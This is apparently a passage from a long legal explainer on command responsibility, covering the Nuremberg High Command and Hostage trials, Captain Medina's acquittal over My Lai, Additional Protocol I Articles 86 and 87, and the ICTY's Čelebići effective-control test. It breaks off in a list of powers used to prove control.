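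A chief of staff also prepares his commander's orders and issues them in the commander's name. In the United Nations War Crimes Commission's reading, the Hostage judges held that a chief of staff was not responsible for the results of orders he had approved as to form and issued on his commander's behalf. The High Command judges said they accepted the acquittals as sound law on their facts. But the passage in the Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) goes on to a much harsher rule, under which a staff officer commits a crime if he puts a criminal idea into the form of a military order, or personally sees that the order reaches the units that will carry it out. It is hard to see how a chief of staff could issue his commander's criminal order without breaking that rule.

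The two tribunals agreed that a chief of staff was not responsible for crimes in which he had no part, because he could not give the troops orders in his own right and could only bring the matter to his commander's attention. Desk officers could still be convicted for their own contributions. The only two life sentences in the High Command case went to Hermann Reinecke and Walter Warlimont, who held posts at the supreme command.

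### An unread report

The defence lawyers in the High Command case thought the Nuremberg tribunals had contradicted one another on basic points of law, and after the sentences they asked for a joint session to resolve this. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the presiding judge replied the next day that there was no conflict.

A hypothetical case tests his answer. A general governs an occupied province and goes on leave for a month. In the second week, his headquarters receives a report that one of his battalions has shot forty villagers, and a clerk files it. The general returns but never reads the report, and some weeks later the battalion shoots forty more.

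Under the Hostage rules, the commander is responsible for the first shooting if the battalion was following a policy he had laid down, even though he was away, unless there are special circumstances. If his deputy had to make a fresh decision in an emergency, the commander is not ordinarily responsible unless he approved of it once he knew. His responsibility for the second shooting is clearer, because from his return he counts as knowing what the report contained, and he did nothing to prevent a repetition.

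Under the High Command test, prosecutors would have to prove that a general knew of his subordinates' crimes and when he learned of them. The judges presumed that von Kuechler knew because his headquarters had received many reports over a long period. A single report filed while a general was on leave would be much weaker evidence. That general would probably be acquitted unless he had avoided the files because he suspected what was in them, which a court could well call wanton disregard.

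Karl von Roques, a defendant in the High Command case, had commanded the rear area of an army group in Ukraine. An April 1942 report to his headquarters showed that 126 prisoners of war at Chernigov had been handed over to the SS security service. He testified that he was on leave in Berlin and never received it. The judges considered this immaterial because he had long known that the security service was murdering people and had had ample time before his leave to stop the handovers.

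Von Roques, like List, governed occupied territory, and in his case the High Command judges quoted the Hostage judgment with approval. Von Leeb had only a right to intervene in how his subordinates governed. Some, but not all, of the difference between the tribunals therefore comes from the defendants' jobs, which supports the presiding judge's view. The High Command judges said that even the commander of an occupied area must know of the crimes, while the Hostage judges were willing to hold his failure to find out against him. If the commander's subordinates had sent no report, the two judgments would point to different verdicts.

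### Toyoda, and what later courts kept

A military tribunal in Tokyo took up the question again when it tried Admiral Soemu Toyoda, a former commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. It asked whether he knew, or with ordinary diligence would have learned, that his subordinates were committing atrocities or that these were routinely tolerated, and whether he had let them continue by punishing no one. Prosecutors also had to prove that he had real authority over the offenders. This test set a much lower threshold for guilt than wanton disregard, and it extended the duty to find out beyond generals who governed occupied territory. The tribunal acquitted Toyoda on all charges in September 1949, which is some evidence, though from only one case, that punishing commanders for negligence does not lead to strict liability.

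Like the Nuremberg judges, the ICTY's judges refused to convict commanders for rank alone, and they kept the substance of the rule on unread reports. They dropped the duty to demand reports from subordinates who send none, although the words "should have known" in the Rome Statute may have revived it for military commanders.

No later court has required "wanton, immoral disregard" before convicting a military commander. The closest standard in current law is the ICC's "consciously disregarded" test for civilian superiors.

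Staff officers can still argue that they had no power to prevent or punish crimes, but a chief of staff whom the troops obeyed in practice as their commander could not rely on the formal limits of his post.

The Hostage judges also thought that formal subordination hardly mattered when a general governed occupied territory. Later courts have instead required effective control, so a prosecutor charging List with command responsibility today would have to show that List could actually have stopped or punished the SS and police units that did some of the shooting.

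## Why was Captain Medina acquitted over the My Lai killings?

Five American combat officers acquitted Captain Ernest Medina on 22 September 1971, after deliberating for an hour. The judge had told them that they could hold him responsible for the massacre at My Lai only if he knew that his soldiers were killing civilians and wrongfully failed to stop them. The US Army's field manual also held a commander responsible if he should have known. This difference may not have decided the case, because the evidence of what Medina knew was disputed and the officers also acquitted him of charges that did not depend on it.

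### The morning of 16 March 1968

Medina led Charlie Company, part of the Army's Americal Division in Vietnam. The company had lost men to mines and booby traps around the village of Son My, which included the hamlet the Army called My Lai 4. On 15 March, after a memorial service for one of the dead, Medina briefed his men on an attack there the next day. According to *My Lai* (Eckhardt, 2000), an essay by the Army lawyer who led the prosecutions, Medina ordered them to burn the houses, kill the livestock, destroy the crops and pollute the wells. He gave no instructions for gathering and protecting civilians. The only people who later said he had also ordered the killings were soldiers who took part in them.

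Helicopters landed the company at about 7.30 in the morning. Intelligence officers had predicted an enemy battalion, but almost nobody resisted. Over the next three hours soldiers raped women, burned houses and shot villagers, many of them in groups beside a trail and in a ditch. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of Medina's platoons, took part in the shooting. Eckhardt puts the dead at about 500. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed to confront Calley, rescued some of the villagers and protested to his superiors.

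Medina stayed mostly on the outskirts, where he could direct his platoons by radio. At about 8.30 he told them to save ammunition. When he came across a group of bodies on the trail, he ordered a cease-fire and the men obeyed. Late that afternoon he asked Calley whether the dead numbered 100 or 200.

The public did not learn of the massacre for more than a year. In March 1969 Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had collected soldiers' accounts on his own initiative, wrote to officials in Washington. The Army investigated, and that November it ordered Lieutenant General William Peers to find out why its first inquiries had failed. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) reprints the main volume of his report, which the Army had kept secret until November 1974. Peers found that people at every level of command in the division had suppressed information about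 the crimes, some unwittingly. He estimated that at least 175 people, and possibly more than 400, had been killed.

### Who stood trial

Goldstein and his co-editors' figures add up to 25 people charged over the massacre or the cover-up. The Army dropped the charges against 19 and tried six, convicting only Calley. The outcomes for the four best-known officers were as follows.

| Officer | Post | Main charges | Outcome |
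|---|---|---|---|
| Lt William Calley | Platoon leader | Premeditated murder | Guilty of 22 murders, March 1971; life sentence, later cut to 20 years and then 10; on parole by late 1975 |
| Capt Ernest Medina | Company commander | Premeditated murder, the largest count later reduced to involuntary manslaughter; assault | Not guilty, September 1971 |
| Col Oran Henderson | Brigade commander | Dereliction of duty, false statements and other offences in the cover-up | Not guilty, December 1971 |
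| Maj Gen Samuel Koster | Division commander | Dereliction of duty and failure to obey regulations in the cover-up | Charges dropped, January 1971; Army reduced him by one rank |

Eckhardt calls this record "abysmal", but he blames obstacles outside the prosecutors' control. About fifteen suspects had already left the Army, and Supreme Court precedent indicated that courts-martial could not try them. A House of Representatives committee had questioned witnesses in private and refused to release the transcripts. At the first trial, the judge barred witnesses whose earlier testimony the defence could not see, and the defendant, Sergeant David Mitchell, was acquitted.

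These problems were real, but Goldstein and colleagues doubt that they explain the whole record, and ask whether the Army could judge itself. Koster's case supports their suspicion. He was still a serving officer, so the problem of discharged soldiers did not arise, yet the Army dropped the charges against him "in the interests of justice" while Calley's trial was under way. Representative Samuel Stratton, who had spent seven months on a congressional inquiry into My Lai, protested that generals were protecting a fellow West Point graduate.

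### From giving the order to failing to stop it

Prosecutors first intended to prove that Medina had ordered the killing of civilians, which would have made him a party to murder. His lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, then asked for a lie-detector test. In November 1970 the Army's examiner concluded that Medina was truthful when he denied giving such an order, but not when he denied knowing of the killings between 7.30 and 9.00. The results were inadmissible at a court-martial, and such tests are a shaky basis for deciding what someone knew at a particular hour. But they convinced the prosecutor, Eckhardt, that Medina had known and done nothing.

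Homer Bigart (1971) reported in the *New York Times* article *Prosecution Says That Medina 'Chose Not to Intervene' at Mylai* that Eckhardt accused Medina of deliberately letting the killing continue and planned to rely heavily on the Yamashita case. Eckhardt argued that Medina's inaction had encouraged and protected the killers, making him guilty of premeditated murder.

Eckhardt had to prove what Medina knew and when, and his witnesses gave him little direct help. In the first three days, only one, John Smail, placed Medina at the scene of a killing. Smail testified that a member of Medina's command group had shot a wounded boy, but that Medina was talking on the radio with his head down and might not have seen it. Two Vietnamese interpreters gave more damaging testimony, saying that when one of them asked Medina why so many civilians were being killed, he answered, "Orders." Frederick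 Widmer, a member of the command group, refused to testify even after the government promised him immunity.

The lie-detector examiner could not discuss his readings, but he could repeat what Medina had told him before the test. Medina had said that he might have realised something was wrong as early as 9.30, and that he felt he had lost control of his men between then and 10.30. The defence argued at trial that he learned of large-scale killing only at 10.25, when he saw between 20 and 28 bodies on the trail. Medina said he knew the time because a helicopter was evacuating a soldier who had shot himself in the foot. The defence said the few bodies he had seen earlier looked like victims of the opening artillery and helicopter fire, and that he thought the continued shooting was his men killing livestock and firing to suppress an enemy they expected to meet.

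Eckhardt did not believe that a commander in constant radio contact had not known for hours what his platoons were doing. But the judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, had ruled that Medina was not liable for killings that took place before he knew about them, and witnesses were vague about when the mass shootings and the cease-fire happened. Five days before the verdict, Howard reduced the main charge from premeditated murder to involuntary manslaughter.

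### The instruction and the field manual

Goldstein and his co-editors also reprint Howard's instructions to the jury and the relevant parts of the Army's 1956 manual on land warfare, FM 27-10. Howard used much of the wording of the manual's paragraph 501, on commanders, but made several changes.

| | Manual, paragraph 501 | Howard's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge, or "should have knowledge, through reports received by him or through other means" | Actual knowledge |
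| Whose crimes | Those of "troops or other persons subject to his control" | The same |
| Stage of the crimes | About to happen, or already committed | Under way or about to happen |
| Failure | No necessary and reasonable steps to ensure compliance with the law of war or to punish violators | Wrongful failure to take necessary and reasonable steps to ensure compliance |

The first change helped Medina most. Howard told the officers that the law required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act", that presence at the scene was not enough, and that they could not infer knowledge from a commander's position alone. Under the manual, prosecutors could also have argued that Medina should have known what was happening from the gunfire without an enemy, the bodies he had already seen and a working radio.

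The prosecutors had asked for this change. Eckhardt explains that his team read paragraph 501 as requiring actual knowledge, which they could prove by circumstantial evidence. An unsigned legal argument reproduced by the website Digital History, apparently from the prosecution's brief, quotes the paragraph in full but limits a commander's criminal responsibility to knowing participation or a knowing failure to intervene. Eckhardt defends the requirement on the ground that a commander who did not know of the crimes would otherwise be guilty merely because of what others did.

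Eckhardt's reading is hard to reconcile with the manual. Circumstantial evidence can already prove actual knowledge, so on his reading the words "or should have knowledge" add nothing. A commander who ignores plain warnings is also at fault himself. Even Parks, who opposed strict liability, concluded in 1973 that commanders could be responsible when they failed to use the means available to learn of a crime and that failure amounted to criminal dereliction.

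Howard's omission of the duty to punish also mattered. Medina admitted he had seen the bodies by 10.25, so a charge of failing to punish the killers would not have required proof of what he knew at 9.30. But prosecutors had charged him with homicide, and a failure to punish the killers afterwards could not have caused deaths that had already happened. Howard's definition of manslaughter required at least 100 deaths resulting from Medina's failure to control his men after he learned of the killing. On its face, this meant prosecutors had to show that at least 100 people died during a period whose beginning and end were both disputed.

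### Was Yamashita judged more harshly?

The contrast with Yamashita is uncomfortable for the United States. An American commission sentenced Yamashita to death without finding that he knew of his troops' crimes. Twenty-five years later, American officers acquitted Medina, one of their own captains, who had been at the edge of the village, within radio range of his company. Unlike Yamashita, Medina also had the protections of an ordinary criminal trial.

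One reply is that the two men were tried under different kinds of law. Paragraph 507 of the manual said that the United States normally brought charges of "war crimes" only against the enemy, and would usually try its own troops under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. The manual also stated that passages not taken from statutes or treaties did not bind courts, so Howard was free to depart from paragraph 501. He was trying a charge of manslaughter, and the Code contained no rule on command responsibility.

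That explains the difference but doesn't quite justify it, because the critics' complaint is that the United States used one kind of law for its enemies and another for itself. Paragraph 501 applied to "military commanders" without mentioning their nationality. Army lawyers also considered charging Calley with violating the laws of war instead of murder. The senior legal officer at Fort Benning went to Washington before the trial to discuss this, among other things, and the Army decided to charge Calley with murder.

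The dispute over the evidence is a stronger reply. Because the timing of events was uncertain and there was a lack of witnesses to what Medina saw, conscientious jurors could have doubted that he knew of the killings early enough to stop them. The officers who judged Yamashita could have had the same doubt about him, so the comparison may be better evidence that his trial was unfair than that Medina's was lenient.

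A jury instructed in the manual's own words might still have acquitted Medina. In the same hour, the five officers also acquitted him of murdering a Vietnamese woman he admitted shooting, and of assaulting a prisoner, although his lawyer acknowledged that Medina had fired two shots over the man's head. Bailey argued that Medina shot the woman by instinct when she seemed to move, and that he never meant to harm the prisoner. Neither charge depended on what Medina knew about the massacre. The officers may have believed him, or they may have been reluctant to convict a fellow officer for what he did in combat.

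### American law since My Lai

In the United States, the Military Commissions Act of 2009 now sets the rule on command responsibility for trials of foreign fighters, such as those held at Guantánamo Bay. It treats a superior commander as a party to a subordinate's crime if he "knew, had reason to know, or should have known" that the subordinate was about to commit it or had done so, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish those responsible. Prosecutors therefore need to meet only the easiest of the three knowledge standards.

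The Act's list of parties to a crime closely follows Article 77 of the Uniform Code, which covers people who commit an offence, aid or command it, or cause someone else to carry it out. Congress added the clause on superior commanders for enemy defendants, and Article 77 has no equivalent. Prosecutors who want to convict an American officer of a subordinate's murder must therefore fit his inaction into one of Article 77's categories, as they tried to do with Medina. Eckhardt called the missing standard "the last unfinished business of My Lai". He had asked the Army's senior lawyer to add one to the official explanation of Article 77, but his draft repeated Howard's requirement of actual knowledge almost word for word, so it would have left American officers with more protection than the Act gives enemy defendants.

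The Uniform Code does allow prosecutors to punish negligent supervision as dereliction of duty, a much less serious offence. In June 1968, three months after My Lai, soldiers in another company of the Americal Division raped two captured nurses, and one of the nurses was shot dead the next morning. A court-martial convicted the company commander, Captain Goldman, of negligently failing to protect the prisoners and of failing to report the death. His final sentence was a reprimand and the loss of $100 a month in pay for a year. One appeal judge thought this far too light. He quoted General MacArthur's condemnation of Yamashita and called it "shamefully applicable" to Goldman.

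Civilian courts have a different gap. The War Crimes Act of 1996 allows them to try Americans for war crimes even after they have left the armed forces, which would have removed the obstacle to prosecuting Medina's discharged soldiers. But as Just Security pointed out in 2020, Title 18, the main federal criminal code, does not include command responsibility. If investigators discovered a massacre only after the company commander had left the military, a federal prosecutor using that code would have to prove that he took part in the crime, for instance by ordering or aiding it. His failure to stop or punish his soldiers would not be enough.

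## What must a commander do before any crime is committed?

A commander must make sure that the troops know the law of war, keep them disciplined, and step in when he learns that they are about to break that law. These duties begin when he takes command. If he neglects them, his own army can punish him, but he is guilty under command responsibility only if a subordinate commits a crime and the other elements are present.

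The main source of these duties is Additional Protocol I. *Command responsibility and failure to act*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 contained no rule on superiors who fail to act and left the question to national law. The ICRC prepared the Protocol's first draft, and a diplomatic conference worked on it from 1974 to 1977. The standard guide to the Protocol is the *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987). Most of its contributors attended the conference in the ICRC's delegation, so they knew the negotiations well, but their reading does not bind any court.

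### Article 87: the duties of commanders

Article 87 is a rule for states. They, and any other party to the conflict, must require three things of their military commanders:

1. to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the competent authorities;
2. to ensure, as far as their level of responsibility allows, that the members of the armed forces under their command know their obligations;
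3. on becoming aware that subordinates are going to commit a breach or have committed one, to take the steps necessary to prevent it and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

The duties to prevent breaches and to act on them cover a commander's own soldiers and "other persons under their control". Because the article requires states to impose these duties, they normally reach an officer through national law, army regulations or standing orders. A state that never imposes them has broken the Protocol, even if its troops behave well.

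The United States, which has never ratified the Protocol, proposed the article a few years after a U.S. court-martial acquitted Captain Medina. Delegates debated the proposal in committee, and their discussions appear in the conference's official records (CDDH). The Philippine delegate thought the article unnecessary, since a commander who failed to prevent his men's crimes could already be charged with criminal negligence. Most of the others supported it but disagreed about who counted as a "commander". The British delegate thought that the clause on starting disciplinary or criminal action could apply only at certain levels of command. The Canadian delegate thought that even a corporal could start such action, and preferred the word "superior".

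The conference kept the word "commander" without defining it. In its online casebook, the ICRC applies the word to everyone from strategic leaders down to non-commissioned leaders with only a few subordinates. The phrase about levels of responsibility makes this broad use workable, because a corporal does not have to provide the same amount of training as a general.

Antonio Cassese, the Italian delegate and later the ICTY's first president, wanted the duty to inform the troops to come before the other specific duties because he saw it as their precondition. The final text does place it before the duty to act on a known breach. He also noted that the proposal did not cover large-scale crimes that a country's highest military authority had adopted as policy. A commander under such a policy can hardly fulfil his duty by reporting to the competent authorities, since they may have given the orders.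 Field Marshal von Leeb faced this problem when he protested to his superiors about Hitler's Commissar Order.

### A camp on its first day

Before any guard has hit anyone, the colonel who runs the prison camp has to make sure that every guard is taught the Geneva Conventions, including new arrivals, though he does not have to teach them himself. His orders also have to be clear. The ICRC's *Command responsibility*, a lesson for officers, tells them to issue "unambiguous, lawful orders" and never to ignore violations. A briefing like Medina's, with detailed instructions for destroying a village and none for protecting its people, falls short of that standard before anyone fires.

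The colonel also needs a way to hear about abuse. If the camp doctor's reports must go through the night-shift sergeant, they may never reach the colonel when the sergeant's own men are the culprits. The Belgian delegate wanted Article 87 to make clear that a procedure for reporting breaches should already exist, and that a commander who found none should set one up.

How a commander must respond to a report depends on his powers. Sandoz and colleagues describe a range of steps, from informing a superior officer or proposing a punishment to imposing one. If the case belongs in court, they expect him to pass it on with whatever evidence he could find. They compare a unit commander in this role to an investigating magistrate. A lieutenant without disciplinary powers can therefore fulfil his duty by writing an honest report to someone who has them.

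Commanders also need to take small offences seriously. *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility* (2022) draws on psychological research to explain how commanders can signal that they tolerate war crimes without ordering any. If a colonel laughs off a stolen blanket or a shove in the food queue, his guards may reasonably conclude that he will not mind a beating. In a passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, ICTY judges held that a superior who had reason to know that a crime was coming and failed to prevent it "cannot make up for his failure to act by punishing the subordinates afterwards".

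### Article 86: failing to act

The first paragraph of the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) obliges states to "repress" grave breaches and "suppress" all other breaches "which result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so". This applies to anyone with a duty to act, including people who command no one, such as a guard who kills a prisoner by withholding the food he was responsible for providing.

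Under the second paragraph, superiors cannot escape criminal or disciplinary responsibility by pointing out that a subordinate committed the breach, if two conditions are met. The superiors must have known that the breach was under way or coming, or must have had "information which should have enabled them to conclude" this, given their situation when it happened. They must also have failed to take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it.

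The paragraph is oddly indirect, because it only prevents superiors from using a subordinate's guilt as a defence and does not declare them guilty of anything. The drafters seem to have assumed that superiors' responsibility already existed, as the post-war trials suggested. The ICTY's Statute kept the same negative form.

The two articles also set different thresholds. Article 87 obliges a commander to act against a particular breach once he is "aware" of it, while Article 86 can make him responsible for a breach he should have recognised from the information he had. A colonel who misreads an obvious warning can therefore be responsible for a breach he was not aware of. The first paragraph of Article 87 covers this case because its general duty to prevent breaches does not depend on awareness.

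### The wording the conference dropped

Article 76 of the ICRC's 1973 *Draft additional protocols*, entitled "Failure to act", became Article 86. The draft made a superior responsible if he knew or "should have known" of the breach. The United States proposed "should reasonably have known". The conference adopted neither phrase and replaced them with a requirement that the superior had information.

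The change helps the colonel whose clerk burned the doctor's report, because prosecutors must point to information he had. ICTY judges later relied on the adopted text to decide how much a superior must have known.

It is less certain that the delegates meant to protect commanders who do not ask questions. According to *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility*, too little of the debate was published to explain the change, and "one can only guess" why the conference added the reference to information. The ICRC treats the treaty's phrase, the ICTY's "had reason to know" and the Rome Statute's "should have known" as essentially the same idea, and adds that a superior who fails to keep himself informed can also be responsible. This position is hard to reconcile with the conference's decision to replace "should have known".

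A further difficulty is that the French text, which is as authoritative as the English, has no equivalent of "should have". It refers only to *des informations leur permettant de conclure*, "information enabling them to conclude". If the doctor's report lists nine men who "fell" during one night, and the colonel is too inexperienced to see what that means, he could argue under the French text that the report did not enable him to conclude anything. That defence is weaker under the English text, because the report *should* have enabled him to.

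Sandoz and colleagues noticed the discrepancy between the English and French texts and gave priority to the French. *"Reason to know"* argues that they misunderstood the English tense, although the mistake does not affect their conclusion. The practical difference is probably small, because information that satisfies the English wording would usually have enabled an officer of ordinary competence to work out what was happening, and both texts require some information to start with.

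### Which breaches are crimes?

Article 87 covers every breach of the Conventions and the Protocol, including minor ones. For example, a camp commander must post the text of the Third Geneva Convention where prisoners can read it, but he would not be imprisoned for forgetting. The phrase "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be" allows minor breaches to be treated as disciplinary matters. The Israeli and Japanese delegates had asked for such a distinction when the committee discussed the duties of commanders.

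The most serious violations are those the Conventions and the Protocol list as *grave breaches*, including wilful killing, torture and inhuman treatment of protected people. States must make these acts crimes and, wherever they took place, either prosecute suspects or hand them over to another state that will. Other serious violations can be war crimes under customary law or the statutes of international courts. States must stop the remaining breaches but can choose how, and disciplinary action is often enough.

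The state also bears responsibility of its own. Under Article 91, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation for violations. It can therefore owe money for a crime that no commander could have foreseen. Applied to the camp, these rules give different results for the colonel and his state:

| What happens | The colonel | His state |
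|---|---|---|
| He never trains the guards, and they harm nobody | Breach of duty; discipline at most | In breach if it never required him to train them |
| Guards withhold prisoners' letters; he knows and does nothing | Normally discipline | Must stop it |
| Guards he never trained kill a prisoner; he had no information that pointed to it | Discipline for the neglect; no command responsibility under Article 86 | Must prosecute the killers; may owe compensation |
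| Guards kill a prisoner after he ignored a warning | Command responsibility | Must prosecute the killers; may owe compensation |

The last row does not settle whether a country must prosecute or hand over a superior who failed to act. The ICRC notes that this duty applies only to grave breaches, and that the treaties do not expressly make a superior's failure to act a grave breach. If the colonel and the guards who did the killing flee abroad, their new host country clearly has to prosecute or hand over the guards, but its duty toward the colonel is less clear. The ICRC answers this by treating his liability as a form of participation in their crime, which some judges and scholars dispute.

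### Should failing to train be a crime?

The colonel in the third row of the table never trained his guards, and he escapes criminal liability even though a prisoner died. *"Reason to know"* argues that international law misses a rare opportunity to deter war crimes when it absolves commanders who fail to train their troops properly. Its main example is a 2020 Australian military inquiry into allegations that the country's soldiers had violated the laws of war in Afghanistan. The inquiry concluded that commanders who had failed to look into their subordinates' suspicious behaviour did not warrant further investigation.

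The best reason for criminalising a failure to train troops is that training works earlier than any other measure. A commander who waits for information about a particular crime may have only hours left to stop it. But a court would have to decide how many hours of instruction are enough, and whether an officer who sends half-trained replacements to the front during a retreat is a criminal. An international trial also seems disproportionate if nobody has been harmed, and an army can dismiss or demote a negligent officer much faster. That last argument depends on armies doing so, which the case of Captain Goldman gives reason to doubt. After soldiers in his company raped two prisoners, an American court-martial only reprimanded him and docked his pay.

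Poor training can still count against a commander once a subordinate has committed a crime. Sandoz and colleagues include the troops' level of training and instruction among the things that may allow a superior to foresee a breach. If the colonel knows that his guards have had no instruction and that several have a history of violence, it is harder for him to claim that the first beating surprised him. His neglect is then part of the evidence of what he could have concluded, although it is not an offence under the doctrine.

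### Customary law and civil wars

Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and it mainly covers wars between states. For other states and other wars, the law on commanders comes largely from custom. In 2005 the ICRC published a study of the customary rules. Under Rule 152, commanders and other superiors are criminally responsible for war crimes committed on their orders. Rule 153 covers their failure to act and follows the ICTY's test, including the words "had reason to know". The ICRC concluded that both rules apply in civil wars too.

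Neither rule makes it a crime to neglect training. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* links commanders' duties to several other rules in the study, including Rule 141 on legal advisers for commanders and Rule 142 on instructing the armed forces. Rule 141 binds states, and Rule 142 binds both states and armed groups, but breaching either rule does not by itself make an officer a criminal.

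There is much less treaty law for civil wars. Additional Protocol II, which the conference adopted alongside Protocol I, has no equivalent of Articles 86 and 87, and the ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) notes that it does not specifically oblige states to repress violations. However, Protocol II applies only to conflicts in which the armed groups fighting the government have a responsible command. In 2003, ICTY appeal judges in the Hadžihasanović case used the idea of responsible command to hold that superiors could be criminally liable in civil wars under customary law. The statutes of the Rwanda tribunal, the Special Court for Sierra Leone and the ICC also apply superior responsibility to civil wars.

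A rebel commander can therefore go to prison for failing to stop her fighters' crimes, although no treaty sets out what she should have done beforehand, as Article 87 does for wars between states. She also has no state to send her manuals, instructors or military prosecutors. Rule 153 requires only measures within her power, but she needs very little equipment to teach her fighters not to kill prisoners.

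## Who counts as a superior?

International criminal law treats a person as a superior if they have effective control over their subordinates, even without a formal rank or appointment. A rebel leader can therefore qualify, while a formally appointed general who lacks effective control does not.

Appeal judges at the ICTY settled the meaning of effective control in February 2001, when they ruled on the Čelebići prison camp in *Prosecutor v Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic, Hazim Delic and Esad Landžo* (2001). They required effective control whether a superior's authority comes from law or appointment (*de jure*) or exists only in practice (*de facto*). The trial judges had defined effective control as the material ability to "prevent and punish" crimes, but the appeal judges wrote "prevent or punish". A camp commander who is fifty kilometres away when his guards beat a prisoner therefore has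 effective control if he can have them arrested the next morning, even though he could not stop the beating.

The judges also required the accused to be senior to the perpetrator in some hierarchy, formal or informal. They imagined two prison guards of equal rank, one of whom could prevent the other's crimes by force of personality or physical strength. They did not think the doctrine covered him, because otherwise any strong or persuasive bystander would have a commander's duties. The guard could still be guilty of aiding the crime if his silence encouraged it.

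### The commander without a letter of appointment

In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces took control of Serb villages around Konjic, in central Bosnia, and held detainees from the villages in a former Yugoslav army base at Čelebići. Guards killed, tortured, raped and beat prisoners. The ICTY tried four men for these crimes. Prosecutors said that Zdravko Mucić commanded the camp, that Hazim Delić was his deputy and that Esad Landžo was a guard. Zejnil Delalić had coordinated the forces in the area and later led a formation called Tactical Group 1.

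Mucić pointed out that no document had ever appointed him. He also argued that a de facto commander must have the same kind of control as an appointed one, and that anything less came too close to strict liability. The judges agreed that a de facto commander needs "substantially similar powers of control", but held that he does not need a formal appointment. They reasoned that many modern wars involve self-proclaimed governments and hastily organised armies, and that requiring a formal appointment would leave courts unable to hold the people who actually run them responsible.

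Much of the evidence of Mucić's power came from Mucić himself and his lawyers. He acknowledged that he had authority over the camp from 27 July 1992 and that he had the "necessary disciplinary powers". His lawyers said that he had used his limited authority to forbid mistreatment, that the offenders had tried to hide their crimes from him, and that discipline was far better when he was there. These statements suggested that the guards answered to him. There was also evidence that he sorted prisoners for release or further detention, arranged transfers and could free people.

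On appeal, Mucić said that his kindness to prisoners came from compassion and strength of character, not from command. The judges replied that compassionate acts could still be evidence of power. His good deeds only helped to establish that the guards obeyed him. The trial judges convicted him because, according to the ICTY's press release on the verdicts, *Celebici Case* (1998), he took no disciplinary action against the guards.

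Mucić also denied having any authority before late July. The judges did not require prosecutors to prove when he became commander, only that he held the position during the period of the charges. They accepted that he was in charge before the end of May. He had admitted going to the camp on 20 May and had interrogated a prisoner there around the end of that month, and a member of the camp's investigating commission described working with him to classify the detainees.

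The trial judges held him responsible as a superior for the murder of nine people and the torture of six, although no witness had said he took part. They sentenced him to seven years. The appeal judges upheld the finding that he was a superior but struck out duplicate convictions, so they sent the sentence back for reconsideration. An ICTY timeline records that he received early release in July 2003.

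### The deputy and the coordinator

The trial judges found that Delić was the camp's deputy commander but acquitted him of command responsibility. Guards feared him, and he sometimes criticised them severely. He once seems to have beaten some prisoners and then told Landžo to carry on. But the judges thought that the guards might simply have feared "an intimidating and morally delinquent individual". He organised the camp's daily activities for Mucić, but the prosecution did not prove that he could punish the guards.

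The appeal judges upheld this acquittal, but their reasons make it a weak precedent on the facts. They could overturn the trial judges' assessment only if no reasonable court could have reached it, so another court might have heard the same witnesses and found that Delić had effective control. The acquittal made limited practical difference to Delić, because the trial judges sentenced him to twenty years for crimes he had committed himself, including murder, rape and torture. The appeal judges later quashed his convictions over one of the killings, according to the summary read out in court, the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001).

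Delalić had more standing outside the camp than Mucić or Delić. Prosecutors said that he had acted for the local War Presidency, the supreme command in Sarajevo and the commission that investigated the detainees, and that he had issued orders about how the camp should function. The trial judges acquitted him on every count because they found no proof, in documents or in his dealings with the staff, that he had authority over the commander, the deputy or the guards. IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trial, reported that the judges had accepted practically all of the defence's argument.

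Late in the trial, prosecutors tried to introduce new evidence about Delalić, including a release form he had signed on 3 July 1992. He had signed it "for" the investigating commission, and the judges already had evidence that he signed such forms on the commission's behalf. The judges refused to admit the new evidence, partly because it proved little and would have delayed a trial that had already lasted about eighteen months.

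### Why influence was not enough

Prosecutors also argued to the appeal judges that, in law, someone was a superior if he had "substantial influence" over the perpetrators or their organisation and so could have done something to prevent the crimes. They relied on trials held after the Second World War.

The judges found little support for the idea in these cases. They set the Hostage case aside because its generals had governed occupied territory. The Tokyo tribunal had mentioned the ability of Yamashita's chief of staff, Akira Muto, "to influence policy", but it might have convicted him for helping to make that policy rather than for failing to stop crimes. In 1999, a trial chamber of the Rwanda tribunal had accepted influence as enough. The judges gave its ruling no weight because the chamber had taken a sentence about Muto from the Čelebići trial judgment and treated it as that judgment's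 own conclusion.

The appeal judges concluded that state practice and court decisions gave too little support to liability based on influence that fell short of effective control. Their survey had a weakness. The Tokyo tribunal had also convicted Koki Hirota, Japan's foreign minister during the massacre at Nanking, for not insisting in cabinet on immediate action to end the atrocities, which sounds like a duty to persuade. The appeal judges quoted this passage but never explained why it did not help the prosecution. Even so, one conviction would not show that states had accepted influence as the general rule, and the judges could punish only what customary law allowed.

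### What a title proves

A formal appointment is still useful evidence. In 2001 the judges said a court may presume that a commander with legal authority has effective control, unless there is proof to the contrary. The ruling left unclear whether a general with a valid appointment had to prove that his men did not obey him.

In *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2008), the ICTY appeal judges said that legal authority gives a court a reasonable basis for presuming that a superior controlled subordinates, but the prosecution must still prove control beyond reasonable doubt if the accused disputes it. The trial judges had asked whether the evidence "reversed" the presumption against Hadžihasanović. The appeal judges said this would have been an error of law if the trial judges had not also looked for positive proof of control.

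A superior can have legal command over someone without effective control over them. In an earlier case, Colonel Vidoje Blagojević had legal command over every member of his brigade, including Momir Nikolić, but the judges found that he did not have effective control over Nikolić in practice.

There is no fixed list of ways to prove control, because customary law does not define the means by which a superior must exercise it. ICTY judges have looked for several powers:

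- giving orders that people obey, since anyone can issue orders that they ignore;
- disciplining people, as Mucić admitted he could;
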